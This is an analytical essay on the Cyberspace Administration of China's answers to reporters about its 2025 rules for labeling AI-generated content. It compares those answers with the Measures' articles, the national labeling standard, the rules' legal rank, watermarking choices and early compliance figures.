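# The Cyberspace Administration of China's answers to reporters on its 2025 AI content labeling measures

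## What the official answers are and which rules they explain

The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Measures) are a set of Chinese rules, in force since September 1, 2025, under which companies and users must mark text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that artificial intelligence has produced. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator and lead author of the Measures, released them on March 14, 2025. Alongside them it published ten answers to reporters' questions, in which an unnamed CAC official explains the new text. The CAC's *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) contains 14 articles. The ten answers take up these subjects:

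1. the background to the Measures
2. the overall approach behind them
3. their scope
4. their relation to the national standard on labeling
5. the content of that standard
6. the duties of service providers
7. the duties of app stores
8. how a user can lawfully obtain content without a visible label
9. prohibited conduct, such as deleting or forging labels
10. the reasons for a transition period of about six months

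Chinese ministries often publish a text of this kind when they issue a rule. The genre is called *da jizhe wen* (答记者问), "answering reporters' questions", and its form hardly varies. The CAC's (2019) answers on its rules for online audio and video services open with a request to introduce the background. Its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), which explains a policy document on AI agents, opens the same way. Governments present these texts on their websites as official commentary. The county government of Guangde, for example, filed Zhang Wei's report of a Justice Ministry official's answers to reporters (2018) under "policy interpretation".

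The questions read more like headings for a prepared statement than like an interview. Answers 7 and 9 repeat provisions of the Measures almost word for word. Answers 2, 4, 5 and 10 are more useful because they give reasons and explain how documents relate, which a reader cannot learn from the articles alone.

### The draft and the three earlier regulations

The CAC issued the Measures jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the National Radio and Television Administration. It had released drafts of the Measures and the labeling standard on September 14, 2024. The public had until October 14 to comment on the draft Measures and until November 13 to comment on the draft standard, according to Conventus Law (2024), a legal publisher.

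The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) that the consultation changed little. A comparison of the two versions mostly supports this, though a few edits have some substance. China Daily (2024) reported that the draft aimed to protect national security and public interests; Article 1 of the final text keeps the public interest but omits national security. The draft also exempted organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Final Article 2 does not state this exemption and defines its scope by citing earlier regulations. The draft had app stores check whether an app offered the required labeling functions, whereas final Article 7 has them ask the developer whether the app generates content and then check the developer's labeling materials.

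At least one request for clarity went unanswered. European companies had asked how to label work that is partly original and partly AI-generated, according to *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content* by SESEC, the European standards office in China. The final definition covers any information generated or synthesized with AI technology and sets no threshold for mixed work.

The duty to label was already some years old by then. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, set out its history in an article of February 2, 2026, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Three regulations came first:

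- **Algorithmic recommendation (2021).** These provisions govern services that use algorithms to select what users see. They introduced the first labeling requirement, at the stage where platforms spread content.
- **Deep synthesis (2022).** "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for generating or altering media by techniques such as face swapping and voice imitation. Article 16 of these provisions requires providers to add labels that do not affect users' experience. Article 17 requires conspicuous labels where the content might confuse or mislead the public.
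- **Generative AI (2023).** These interim measures carried the labeling duty over to generative AI services.

Of the three regulations, the Measures rely most on the deep synthesis provisions. Article 4 of the Measures, on visible labels, applies to the services listed in Article 17 of those provisions, and Article 5, on labels inside files, refers back to their Article 16. Accordingly, the CAC official presents the Measures in answer 2 as a refinement of existing requirements. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), written by lawyers outside China, also describes the new rules as implementing the labeling requirements of the three regulations.

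### Explicit and implicit labels

Article 3 divides labels into two types. An explicit label is a mark in text, sound or graphics that a user can plainly perceive. One example is the words "generated and synthesized by artificial intelligence" (人工智能生成合成) in the lower right corner of a picture.

An implicit label is a mark that a provider adds to a file's data by technical means and that users do not readily notice. The Measures require it in the file metadata, the descriptive information embedded in a file's header that records its source, attributes and use. An image file might thus contain an entry named "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, that identifies the company whose service made the picture. The format comes from the labeling standard, GB 45438-2025, which the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity Technology: Labeling Method for Content Generated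 by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The entry has seven fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if someone suspects that it is |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service, the service that made the content |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the generation service |
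| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the dissemination platform, the service on which users publish the content |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

A generation service that writes this entry for the first time puts its own name and number in both the producer and propagator fields. A social network or video site that later carries the file adds its own details as propagator. The standard allows only one such label per file, so the entry does not record every platform that has carried the file. Yu confirms that it keeps information only on the final dissemination platform.

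### How the Measures and the standard divide the work

In Answer 4, the official says that the Measures set management requirements and define the responsibilities of everyone who makes or spreads AI-generated content, but do not specify how to carry them out. The labeling standard provides the methods.

Article 4 of the Measures contains some operational detail. For video, it requires a conspicuous label on the opening frame and another at a suitable place around the player. The standard defines "conspicuous" for the label in the picture. The label must be text that mentions both AI and generation or synthesis, and it must appear at an edge or corner of the frame. The height of the characters must be at least 5 percent of the length of the frame's shortest side, and the label must stay up for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. A company with only the Measures would know that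 it had to label a video and roughly where, but not whether a label was large enough.

Article 11 of the Measures requires service providers to comply with mandatory national standards, and the introduction to the matching standard lists the Measures among the rules it supports. Both documents took effect on the same day. Trivium China noted that Chinese regulators rarely release a regulation and a matching standard together, and took the joint release as a sign of closer coordination between policymakers and engineers.

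In answer 5, the official says the standard does three things. It specifies how generation services should add explicit labels to each type of content. It also specifies how they should write the metadata label, so that dissemination platforms can easily recognize AI-generated files and have a basis for warning the public. Finally, it reserves space in the metadata for security information, such as a record of whether the label is intact and still matches the content.

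Ordinary metadata is easy to edit, but the reserved fields can be used to detect changes. In one method shown in an appendix to the standard, the generation service runs the metadata through a hash algorithm, which turns it into a short string of characters, and stores the string in ReservedCode1. If somebody later changes the metadata, hashing it again gives a string that doesn't match the stored one. The standard allows providers to store such information there but doesn't require it. In answer 5, the official likewise says that the fields "can be used" for protection and leave room for labeling technology to develop.

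Practice guides form a third layer below the standard. On March 14, 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee also approved a guide with the coding rules for service providers, so that companies would know what code to enter in the name fields. The CAC announced the guide in its press release (reprinted by zgm.cn, 2025) on the Measures and said that guides on particular file formats and uses would follow. Yu calls the arrangement "1+1+N", meaning one normative document, one mandatory standard and a number of practice guides.

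The Chinese text of answer 2 calls the standard mandatory and gives no number for it. But the English version in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* gives the number as "GB/T XXXX-2025", which would make compliance voluntary. In China, "GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one, as Geopolitechs explains in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

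### A normative document, not legislation

In the Chinese text of answer 2, the official says that the Measures refine earlier rules "as a normative document" (作为规范性文件). In answer 4, the official says that they set requirements mainly "at the legislative level" (从立法层面). The same English translation omits the first phrase but keeps the second, so someone reading only the English would take the Measures for legislation.

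The 2025 labeling measures are not law in the strict sense. They are a normative document, the term for generally applicable administrative documents that rank below formal legislation. In Chinese written law, national laws rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations, with local regulations and the rules of ministries and local governments further down. China Daily's English text of the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) has chapters for all of these but none for normative documents.

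The Measures rank below the CAC's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services* (2022), as the way each was issued shows. The heads of three agencies signed the Provisions as a numbered ministerial order, the form used for departmental rules. The Measures went out as a notice asking provincial offices to follow them conscientiously. Article 13 of the Measures is consistent with the lower rank, since it leaves penalties to existing laws, regulations and rules.

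The phrase in answer 4 is probably loose usage. The official is contrasting the Measures with a technical standard, and a set of duties resembles law more than a table of metadata fields does. The CAC's press release is similarly loose when it mentions public calls for faster "dedicated legislation" and presents the Measures as a response. Answer 2 is the better guide to the Measures' formal status, and Yu was still using its term in 2026.

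The rank matters most in court, under a procedure that He Haibo, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes in *On Courts' Incidental Review of Normative Documents* (2021). A company that challenges an official decision can ask the court, under Article 53 of the Administrative Litigation Law, to examine the normative document behind the decision, though nobody can sue to have the document itself struck down. If the judges find the document unlawful, under Article 64 they disregard it in that case and send the issuing body a recommendation. Article 53 does not cover departmental rules, so a company can challenge the Measures this way but not the deep synthesis provisions.

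In practice, Chinese courts rarely review normative documents or find them unlawful. They took more than 650,000 first-instance administrative cases between January 2016 and October 2018, and by the Supreme People's Court's count about 3,880 of them, or 0.6 percent, involved such a review. He also cites a study of 907 cases in which the issue arose, where courts found the document unlawful in 21. He thinks weak supervision gives normative documents almost the same effect as law, and that some enforcement officers know the documents but not the law. A company would be unwise to treat the Measures as optional because of their low rank.

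The official answers have an even weaker claim to authority. They have no document number or addressee, and none of the measures' 14 articles gives them force. Still, an agency's reading of its own rules can matter a good deal. In He's view, courts should look at a document's substance rather than its title, and an agency's interpretation of how to apply the law is a normative document even though it creates no new norm. In one case He describes, the police lost on appeal, the Ministry of Public Security then issued a reply favorable to them, and prosecutors used that reply to contest the judgment. He argues that a court should check the legality of such an interpretation before relying on it.

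Research on similar documents suggests the same. Peng Zhongli (2024), in *Research on the Reply Documents of the Supreme People's Court*, found that courts often use that court's replies, which include its answers to reporters, as reasons for a judgment and sometimes as its legal basis. Peng would prefer that the replies inform judges without binding them. The comparison is imperfect because a supreme court has an authority over judges that an internet regulator lacks. Song Hualin and Zhao Jingyao (2024), in *The Procedure for Making Policy Statements in American Administrative Law*, compare Chinese guidance documents with the policy statements of US agencies, which have no legal force but may bind people in practice.

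The CAC's answers probably work in much the same way. The agency leads enforcement, so a company has good reason to plan around its answers, but they cannot amend the Measures. If an answer and an article differ, the article should prevail.

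## Who is covered, who must verify and who must declare

Answers 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 cover who must do what. They follow the Measures' articles closely except on when a visible label is compulsory and what users must do before they publish. None of the ten answers explains the most elaborate duty in the Measures, the checks that dissemination platforms must run on uploads.

### Scope and the exception for separate rules

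Article 2 applies the Measures to online service providers covered by the three earlier regulations, and the official repeats this in answer 3. The deep synthesis provisions alone cover any company or individual that uses the technology to provide an internet information service in China. They define the technology to include question-and-answer chat, text-to-speech, image restoration and 3D reconstruction. Under the labeling standard, a company that offers its model to the public through a programming interface also counts as a generation service.

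The Measures apply to users as well as companies, although neither Article 2 nor answer 3, which covers scope, mentions users. Article 10 requires users to declare AI-generated content and prohibits any organization or individual from tampering with labels.

In the second half of answer 3, the official adds an exception: where an activity has separate labeling provisions, those provisions apply. The official draws this rule from two clauses. Under the deep synthesis provisions, laws or administrative regulations that provide otherwise take precedence. Under the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, so do separate state provisions on activities such as news publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation.

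None of the Measures' 14 articles contains this rule. Article 11 suggests the opposite, because it requires service providers to comply with other laws, rules and mandatory standards in addition to the Measures. The official seems to assume that Article 2 brings in the two clauses along with the regulations it cites. That reading is reasonable, but the clauses' limits would then apply too. The deep synthesis clause gives precedence only to laws and administrative regulations, and a ministry's own rule is neither. A film studio could rely on the generative AI clause, which mentions its industry. A bank that wanted to follow a financial regulator's labeling rule instead of the Measures would have little to cite except answer 3.

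Micro-dramas, which are series with a continuous plot and episodes of under 20 minutes, are the clearest case so far of an activity with its own labeling rule. The National Radio and Television Administration, one of the four agencies that issued the Measures, published rules for micro-dramas on July 31, 2026, and Beijing News (2026) printed the text in *Measures for the Development of Micro-Dramas Published*. Article 34 of those rules requires producers and broadcasters to put a notice in a conspicuous place in every episode of a micro-drama made with AI. According to the technology news site TechNode, the industry released 367,000 micro-dramas in the first half of 2026, and more than 74 percent of them were AI-generated.

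The micro-drama rules place the duty on whoever produces or broadcasts the series, whereas the Measures require the AI tool's provider to label the video. Unlike the Measures, the micro-drama rules also cover cable television and public screens, and they apply whether or not viewers might be confused. A producer who lawfully obtains unlabeled footage from a video generator and cuts it into 60 episodes must still put a notice in every episode.

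But the example supports only part of answer 3. Article 34 also requires producers and broadcasters to follow the relevant national rules, so it adds to the Measures without exempting anyone from them. If the two conflicted, the micro-drama rules would probably prevail even without answer 3, because TechNode describes them as a departmental regulation, which ranks above a normative document such as the Measures.

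### What generation services must label

In answer 6, the official says service providers should add explicit labels to AI-generated text, audio, images, video, virtual scenes and similar content, and attaches no condition. Geopolitechs' English version broadens the statement further by adding "all", which is not in the Chinese.

Article 4 is narrower. It requires explicit labels only from services that fall under Article 17, paragraph 1, of the deep synthesis provisions. That paragraph covers the following services where they may cause the public to be confused or mistaken:

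- chat and writing services that imitate a natural person
- services that synthesize or imitate voices
- services that generate, swap or manipulate faces, or manipulate poses
- services that create or edit realistic immersive scenes
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it

The last item takes in almost every generation service, so the confusion test is the main limit on coverage. The official quotes that test in answer 8 but not in answer 6. An appendix to the labeling standard adds text-to-image, music and text-to-video services to the typical cases and repeats the test. The CAC's press release, as reprinted by zgm.cn, also limits explicit labels to services under Article 17, paragraph 1. Answer 6 therefore looks like a careless summary rather than a sign that the CAC wanted a wider duty.

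The Measures do not say when confusion is likely. A service that restores old family photographs could argue that a sharper copy of a real picture misleads nobody and needs no visible label. That argument is much weaker if the service also invents faces where the print has worn away. A company that relied on answer 6 would label both pictures, which is safer. Even a service outside paragraph 1 has a lesser duty under paragraph 2 of Article 17 to offer a labeling function and tell users that they may use it.

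When Article 4 requires an explicit label, its position depends on the medium. Text needs a written notice or symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or a conspicuous notice on the screen around it. Audio needs a spoken or rhythmic cue at one of the same points, or a notice in the interface. An image needs a notice in a suitable place, and a virtual scene needs one on its opening screen. If the service lets users download, copy or export the content, the file itself must contain an explicit label. A chatbot that displays its only notice at the bottom of the chat window must therefore add a label to the file when a user exports the text.

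The confusion test does not apply to implicit labels, which are placed in metadata. Article 5 of the labeling measures relies on Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions, which covers everything that people generate or edit with a service, so answer 6 is right to state this duty without a condition. The restored photograph needs an implicit label even if it could not mislead anyone. The label must record whether the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and the provider's number for the content.

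Answer 6 ends with providers' duty under Article 8 to explain labeling methods and styles in the user agreement. It omits Article 12, which requires providers to submit material on their labeling when they register algorithms with the regulator or undergo security assessments. It also omits the duties of dissemination platforms, although Article 2 treats them as service providers too.

### What app stores must check

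Answer 7 restates Article 7, which requires app stores to ask developers about AI generation and check their labeling materials. Stores do not have to test whether an app labels its output. Article 7 also does not define the materials or specify what should happen if a developer has none. Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions already required app stores to verify that deep synthesis apps had completed their security assessments and registrations, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that broke state rules. A store that found no labeling materials could presumably use those powers, but the official does not mention them.

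### How a dissemination platform checks an upload

Answer 5 comes closest to addressing Article 6, with a remark about giving platforms a basis for warning the public. The official never explains what a platform should do when the metadata is missing. Geopolitechs reported, however, that Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the drafters gave considerable attention to platforms' obligations when an upload lacks a label it should have.

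Article 6 sets out a sequence of checks:

1. The platform looks for an implicit label in the file metadata. If the metadata clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform puts a conspicuous notice beside the content saying that it is.
2. If the platform finds no implicit label but the user has declared the content to be AI-generated, the notice says that it may be.
3. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI generation, the notice says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

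Whichever notice it gives, the platform must also add the content's AI status, the platform's name or code, and the number it assigns to the content to the file's metadata. It enters the status as 1, 2 or 3 in the Label field defined by the labeling standard, in the same order as the three notices.

Suppose someone uses a text-to-video service to make a clip of a flooded street. The service puts a visible label on the opening frame and writes its name, a content number and the value 1 into the metadata. The table shows three different uploads of the clip to the same video platform.

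| Upload | Evidence available to the platform | Notice beside the clip | What the platform writes into the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Metadata from the generation service | This is AI-generated | Status 1, the platform's name or code, its number for the clip |
| Copy without metadata, which the user declares | The user's declaration | This may be AI-generated | Status 2, the platform's name or code, its number for the clip |
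| Copy without metadata, which the user does not declare | The label on the opening frame, or other traces | This is suspected to be AI-generated | Status 3, the platform's name or code, its number for the clip |

If the user also cuts the opening frame and the platform detects no other traces, Article 6 requires no notice and no new metadata. Viewers then see the clip as they would see real footage of a flood. The article does not specify how thoroughly a platform must check for traces, probably partly because of the official's concern with cost.

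An honest declaration produces only "may be", and the Measures give no reason. The most likely reason is that a platform cannot verify a user's word, whereas an implicit label normally comes from the service that made the content. A declaration also doesn't restore the metadata a file has lost. The original upload keeps the generation service's name in its metadata alongside the platform's, but for the copies Article 6 requires the platform to add only its own details, so nobody can tell from the file which service made the clip.

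Article 6 does not clearly cover what happens if a second user downloads the copy with status 3 and posts it on another platform. The file now has an implicit label, so the rules for files without one do not apply. But the label records only a suspicion, so the metadata does not clearly identify the clip as AI-generated either. It would be sensible for the new platform to repeat the "suspected" notice, though the article does not specify this. The Measures also give users no procedure for contesting a notice, which matters most to someone whose real footage a platform has wrongly flagged.

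Someone reading in English could easily miss the three grades of certainty. According to Geopolitechs' summary of Article 6, the platform must clearly inform the public in each case that the content is AI-generated, although its full translation of the article distinguishes the three. An eleventh answer explaining these grades would have been more useful than answers 7 and 9.

Article 6 also requires platforms to provide a labeling function and to remind users to declare AI-generated content. Under the Measures, a user could ignore the reminder. In May 2026 the regulator required platforms to make labeling a compulsory step before a short video is published, as Xinhua reported in *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The uploader must choose from a fixed list of categories that covers fictional as well as AI-generated material, so someone who wants to hide a short video's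 origin now has to choose a false label.

### What users may obtain and what they must declare

Article 9 permits but does not require a generation service to supply content without a visible label when a user asks for it. The service must first set out the user's labeling duties and responsibility for the content in the user agreement. It must also keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months.

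In answer 8, the official says the route exists because people need such content for practical purposes and industry had asked for it. An advertising designer, for instance, might not want "generated by artificial intelligence" in the corner of every draft. The official mentions the agreement and the logs but not the six-month retention period, so a company relying on the answer alone would not know how long to keep its records.

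Article 9 removes only the explicit label. Article 5 still requires a label in the metadata, so the designer's picture should contain a record of its origin. If the designer posts the file unchanged on a social network, the platform should find that record and put a notice beside the picture. People can therefore work with content that has no explicit label, but they shouldn't be able to pass it off as real on a platform, at least while the metadata survives.

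The official then says in answer 8 that users may publish such content only after they have declared its origin and added an explicit label. Article 10 has different wording. It says that users who publish AI-generated content through an online dissemination service should declare it and use the service provider's labeling function. Three differences follow:

- **Timing.** Answer 8 makes declaring and labeling a condition of publication. Article 10 imposes the same two duties but does not say that publication must wait for them.
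- **Method.** Answer 8 could suggest that users must edit a label into the content itself. Article 10 asks them only to use the function that the service provides.
- **Place of publication.** Answer 8 speaks of publishing to the public in general, which could include a printed poster. Article 10 covers only online dissemination services.

The methods differ less than they appear to. Article 3 counts a notice in the interface as an explicit label, so a user who ticks the platform's "AI-generated" box, which puts a notice beside the post, has arguably followed answer 8. The labeling function in Article 10 is presumably the platform's own, since Article 6 requires platforms to provide one. Article 10 has this meaning in the English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Answer 8's advice on timing is sensible,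 because a declaration made a day after a post goes up does little for the people who have already seen it. But answer 8 has less legal force than the measures, so it cannot turn that advice into a legal condition or extend Article 10 to people who post.

Article 10 requires users to declare AI-generated content whether or not it could confuse people. A generation service can leave the visible label off a harmlessly restored photograph, but the user who posts it must still declare it if it counts as AI-generated content. Under Article 17, paragraph 2, of the deep synthesis provisions, users of services outside paragraph 1 "may" add a conspicuous label. The Measures thus seem to turn an option in a higher-ranking rule into a duty. None of the official's ten answers addresses this.

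Answer 9 accurately restates the second paragraph of Article 10. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels the Measures require, or provide tools or services that help others do so. Nobody may harm other people's lawful rights through improper labeling either. A seller who marked a competitor's genuine product photographs as AI-generated might break that last rule.

The deep synthesis provisions already forbade people to delete, alter or conceal labels by technical means. The Measures extend the ban to forgery, tools and improper labeling, but they also add the word "maliciously" (恶意), which the older ban lacks. Neither the article nor the answer defines it. Someone who strips the metadata from a fake news video to deceive viewers is clearly covered. A messaging app that loses the metadata whenever it compresses a picture probably is not, though it may still violate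 the older, stricter wording. In either case, the next platform receives a file without an implicit label and has to rely on the user's declaration or on whatever traces it can detect.

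## The regulator's case for low-cost labels

The CAC left digital watermarks optional, although they are harder to lose than metadata. A watermark is part of the content itself, for instance tiny changes to a picture's pixels, so it can survive when an app discards the file's header. Answers 1, 2 and 10 give the CAC's reasons, most of which concern cost.

### What the labels are for

In answer 1, the official says AI has made it easy to produce text, pictures, audio and video in huge quantities. This helps the economy, but people also misuse the tools, and false information spreads faster. The CAC wants labels to prompt users to watch for false information. It also wants to raise safety "at reasonable cost" (以合理成本) and to promote the use of AI in chatbots, content production and design.

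The official gives no examples of misuse, but Geopolitechs lists several recent ones. After an earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, in January 2025, a widely circulated picture of a child trapped under rubble turned out to be AI-generated. A few months earlier, videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. Four days before the CAC released the Measures, an internet user surnamed Xu used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story about a celebrity gambling away a fortune abroad.

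Labels would probably help most with the earthquake picture. Many people who share such a picture believe it is real, so they have no reason to remove its metadata. If the metadata survived, every platform that received the picture would have to put a notice beside it. Labels would help less with Xu's story, because text pasted into a post has no file metadata and anyone who wants to deceive readers can delete a visible label before posting.

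In answer 2, the official says that the Measures address three questions: what content AI generated, who generated it, and where it was generated from. In an article that Geopolitechs translated, law professor Zhang Linghan writes that explicit labels show what AI generated, while implicit labels show who generated it and who spread it. Her version of the third question is closer to what the metadata record, since they have a field for the platform but none for a place.

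The metadata identify the company whose service made a picture, but not the person who typed the prompt. To find that person, investigators would have to ask the company to match the content number against its user records. Article 12 of the Measures seems to provide for such requests, because it requires service providers to share labeling information and to help prevent and combat crime.

### Why watermarks stayed optional

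The official's main concession, in answer 2, is that adding implicit labels to text and digital watermarks to multimedia files is still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs, so the CAC does not require either. Article 5 of the Measures likewise only encourages watermarks, and the Standardization Administration of China's labeling standard permits them but sets no requirements for them. The national cybersecurity standards committee had said in May 2024 that it would draft a guide to watermarking, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced TC260 Digital Watermarking Technology Implementation Guide*.

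Text is harder to watermark because it has no pixels to alter, so the watermark has to lie in the statistical pattern of the words. Companies could already do this when the official spoke. *Invisible Watermarks Go Live, and AI Writing Begins to Leave Traces* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that Google extended its SynthID watermark to text from its Gemini models in 2024. The article also describes a watermark that Anthropic announced for text from new Claude models released on or after August 2, 2026. That watermark survives copying and pasting and some editing, though Anthropic acknowledges that heavy rewriting or translation can make it undetectable.

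The technical objection was therefore too broad in March 2025, at least for the largest companies, and it is weaker now. The argument from cost has held up better. A cheap label that nearly every company can add may protect the public more than a robust one that only a few can afford. If small services could not meet a watermarking rule, much of their output would go unlabeled, and people used to labels might assume it was real. The official does not state this argument explicitly, but it is probably the best reason for the decision.

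### Three cheaper forms

Answer 2 offers three low-cost methods instead: symbols in text, rhythms in audio, and metadata in files.

The text symbol is a small corner mark (角标) containing the letters "AI". A service can use it in place of a written notice such as "AI-generated". In his February 2026 article, Yu Yonghe compares the mark to the "TM" beside a trademark and the "CCC" mark on products that have passed China's compulsory certification. Yu says it barely interferes with reading or later editing.

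The audio cue is a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "A" and "I". The alternative is a spoken notice at normal speed, which the labeling standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that pace, the eight-character phrase in the standard's sample picture label, "generated and synthesized by artificial intelligence", would take three to four seconds to say. The standard treats each exchange with a voice assistant or navigation service as having its own beginning and end, so a driver might hear the phrase with every direction unless the service put a notice on the screen instead.

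The rhythm is much shorter, but it means nothing to listeners who don't know the code. Article 3 requires only that users can plainly perceive an explicit label, and people can perceive a rhythm without understanding it. The cue will inform the public only if someone teaches them what it means.

Metadata labels take little work to add because a service writes a short string to the file's header and leaves the content alone. The string's values are mainly ordinary single-byte characters. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin Xin, 2025) quotes Zhang Zhen, a senior engineer at China's national computer emergency response center, who told the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that the fields record critical information with little disruption to how systems process and transmit metadata. A platform can also read the string without a special detector for each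 company's watermark.

### The six-month transition

In answer 10, the official says the rules did not apply at once because companies needed time to understand them, build capacity and develop the necessary functions. The CAC set a period of "about six months" based on how complex labeling is and what it had learned from pilots.

The period was six months from February 28, 2025, the date of issue on the standard, but five and a half from the public release on March 14. Companies had also seen drafts the previous September. The European Union allowed much longer. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the labeling duties began to apply two years later, with four more months for systems already on the market, as the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains. The CAC could defend a short deadline more easily because it was asking for simpler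 technology.

The official gives no results from the pilots. Yu later wrote that several leading internet platforms took part in them. Tests on such platforms can show that labeling works at scale, but not how hard it is for small companies, which had to meet the same deadline as everyone else under the Measures.

### What Yu added in 2026

Yu's article defends the same rules more fully. The table separates what the CAC and the standards authorities published in March 2025 from what Yu added eleven months later.

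| Design choice | Published in 2025 | Added by Yu in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks are optional | They are technically difficult or may raise companies' costs (answer 2) | They are robust, but too complex for many small and medium-sized sites |
| Short labels for text and audio | They are cheap and practical (answer 2) | Longer labels disturb readers and listeners more than they disturb viewers of pictures or video |
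| Metadata record only the last platform | A file may carry only one metadata label (the standard, which gives no reason) | Recording every platform would allow tracing but raise transmission, storage and processing costs |
| Platforms need not run AI detection | A platform that detects traces of AI must add a notice (Article 6) | Platforms' ability to recognize AI content is limited, so user declarations and visible traces fill the gap |

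Yu concedes more than the official did, accepting that the industry regards watermarking as a robust solution and that a record of the whole chain would make content easier to trace. But he argues that the rules have to suit the many sites with modest technical skills. More capable companies can add their own protection, using the reserved metadata fields and the practice guides from the national cybersecurity standards committee.

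This argument is stronger for dissemination platforms than for generation services. A small forum can hardly be expected to build a watermark detector. But generation services add the watermarks, and Yu's list of major services includes Doubao and DeepSeek, whose developers have plenty of technical skill. The CAC could have required watermarks from large generation services and let small platforms ignore them.

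One objection is that a watermark is useless if nobody reads it. The EU's code of practice on AI labeling, published in June 2026, addresses this by requiring companies that sign it to supply detection tools, in most cases free of charge, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The AI provider therefore bears the cost. Yu does not discuss this option.

The regulator does not say in any of its ten answers whether Article 6 requires platforms to look for traces of AI. Yu makes clear that they don't have to, though they must still check the metadata. This keeps costs down, but it discourages platforms from investing in detection, because those that do will find more content that needs a notice and have more work than less careful competitors.

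Yu leaves the decision on watermarks open. He says work will continue on watermarking and on ways for platforms to recognize one another's implicit labels. He also plans guides for AI agents and virtual humans, neither of which the official mentioned in 2025.

### The supporters and their claim of consensus

Several Chinese experts published articles in support of the Measures. The best known have ties to the state:

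- **Zhang Linghan** has advised on China's AI rules and served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. She argues that labels help users understand what a product does and help regulators trace content, as well as curbing false information. She expects the system to move in time from checking whether a label exists to judging whether it is reliable enough.
- **Jin Bo** is deputy director of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, one of the four agencies that issued the Measures. He stresses that the rules bring app stores into the chain of responsibility. He also sees a shift from reviewing content after publication to controlling risk when AI generates it.
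- **Zhang Zhen**, whose employer is a state technical body, presents the Measures as a Chinese contribution to global governance that will make AI easier to audit and trace.

The press also made the argument about cost. *AI Governance Should Balance Innovation, Responsibility* (Lin, 2025), in Science and Technology Daily, praised the rules for avoiding complex or expensive technology and noted that AI companies had contributed to the standard. These writers are useful for understanding official thinking, but their agreement is not independent evidence that the low-cost labels work.

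Zhang Linghan and Jin Bo both say that labeling has become an international consensus or norm. Zhang Linghan cites a UN resolution, a US technical report, a Singaporean framework, a British bill that had received only its first reading, and the EU's AI Act. When she wrote, only the EU act was binding law, and its labeling duties did not yet apply.

The EU's rules now apply, and they support the regulator's claim only in part. There is broad agreement that AI content needs labels, but not that low-cost labels are enough. The EU requires AI providers to mark their output in machine-readable form, but it requires visible disclosure only for deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest (Sekwenz, 2026, *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*). Its voluntary code of practice, which had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026 according to the European Commission, generally calls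 for both signed metadata and invisible watermarks because no single technique is enough.

### Help for industry and silence on penalties

The official presents labeling as a way to help industry as well as control content. Answer 1 links less misuse with wider use of AI, and one of the four principles in answer 2 is to balance development and security. In answer 4, the official says that the Measures omit operational requirements to promote innovation. That reason is weak, since the mandatory standard sets those requirements.

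Yu puts more weight on control. He writes about savings for companies, but also about a "clean and upright" internet and national security. The CAC's draft listed national security as an aim in Article 1, but the CAC later removed it.

None of the ten answers mentions penalties, and the Measures set no fines of their own. In the EU, a company that fails to mark AI output can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

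Users in China can still face consequences. Jin Xin describes a film review that a platform marked as suspected AI content and then recommended to far fewer people. The platform's own rules, which predate the Measures, also allow it to collapse such posts or suspend accounts when users fail to disclose AI use. The police also had their own powers. On March 14, 2025, the day the CAC released the Measures, the Ministry of Public Security announced that Xu had received eight days of administrative detention after its investigation into the gambling rumor.

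## Doubts about the explanation and the evidence since September 2025

Four months after the Measures took effect, Yu Yonghe wrote that the main generation services and dissemination platforms had "largely complied". He cited totals and a survey, which remain the regulator's best evidence that labeling works, but neither can show how much AI content goes unlabeled.

### What Yu's figures measure

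In the article that Geopolitechs translated, Yu says major generation services had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content and given users more than 1 billion labeled files. Yu also says dissemination platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had put notices on more than 220 million pieces.

The 220 million and 150 billion totals count different things, so their ratio, about 0.15 percent, is not a compliance rate. The larger total includes text, so it presumably covers chatbot replies that nobody published. The smaller one may include content from services outside Yu's list, and may count the same picture many times if many people posted it. The 1 billion files are a closer match for the 220 million, since people can upload files, but many probably never left the user's device.

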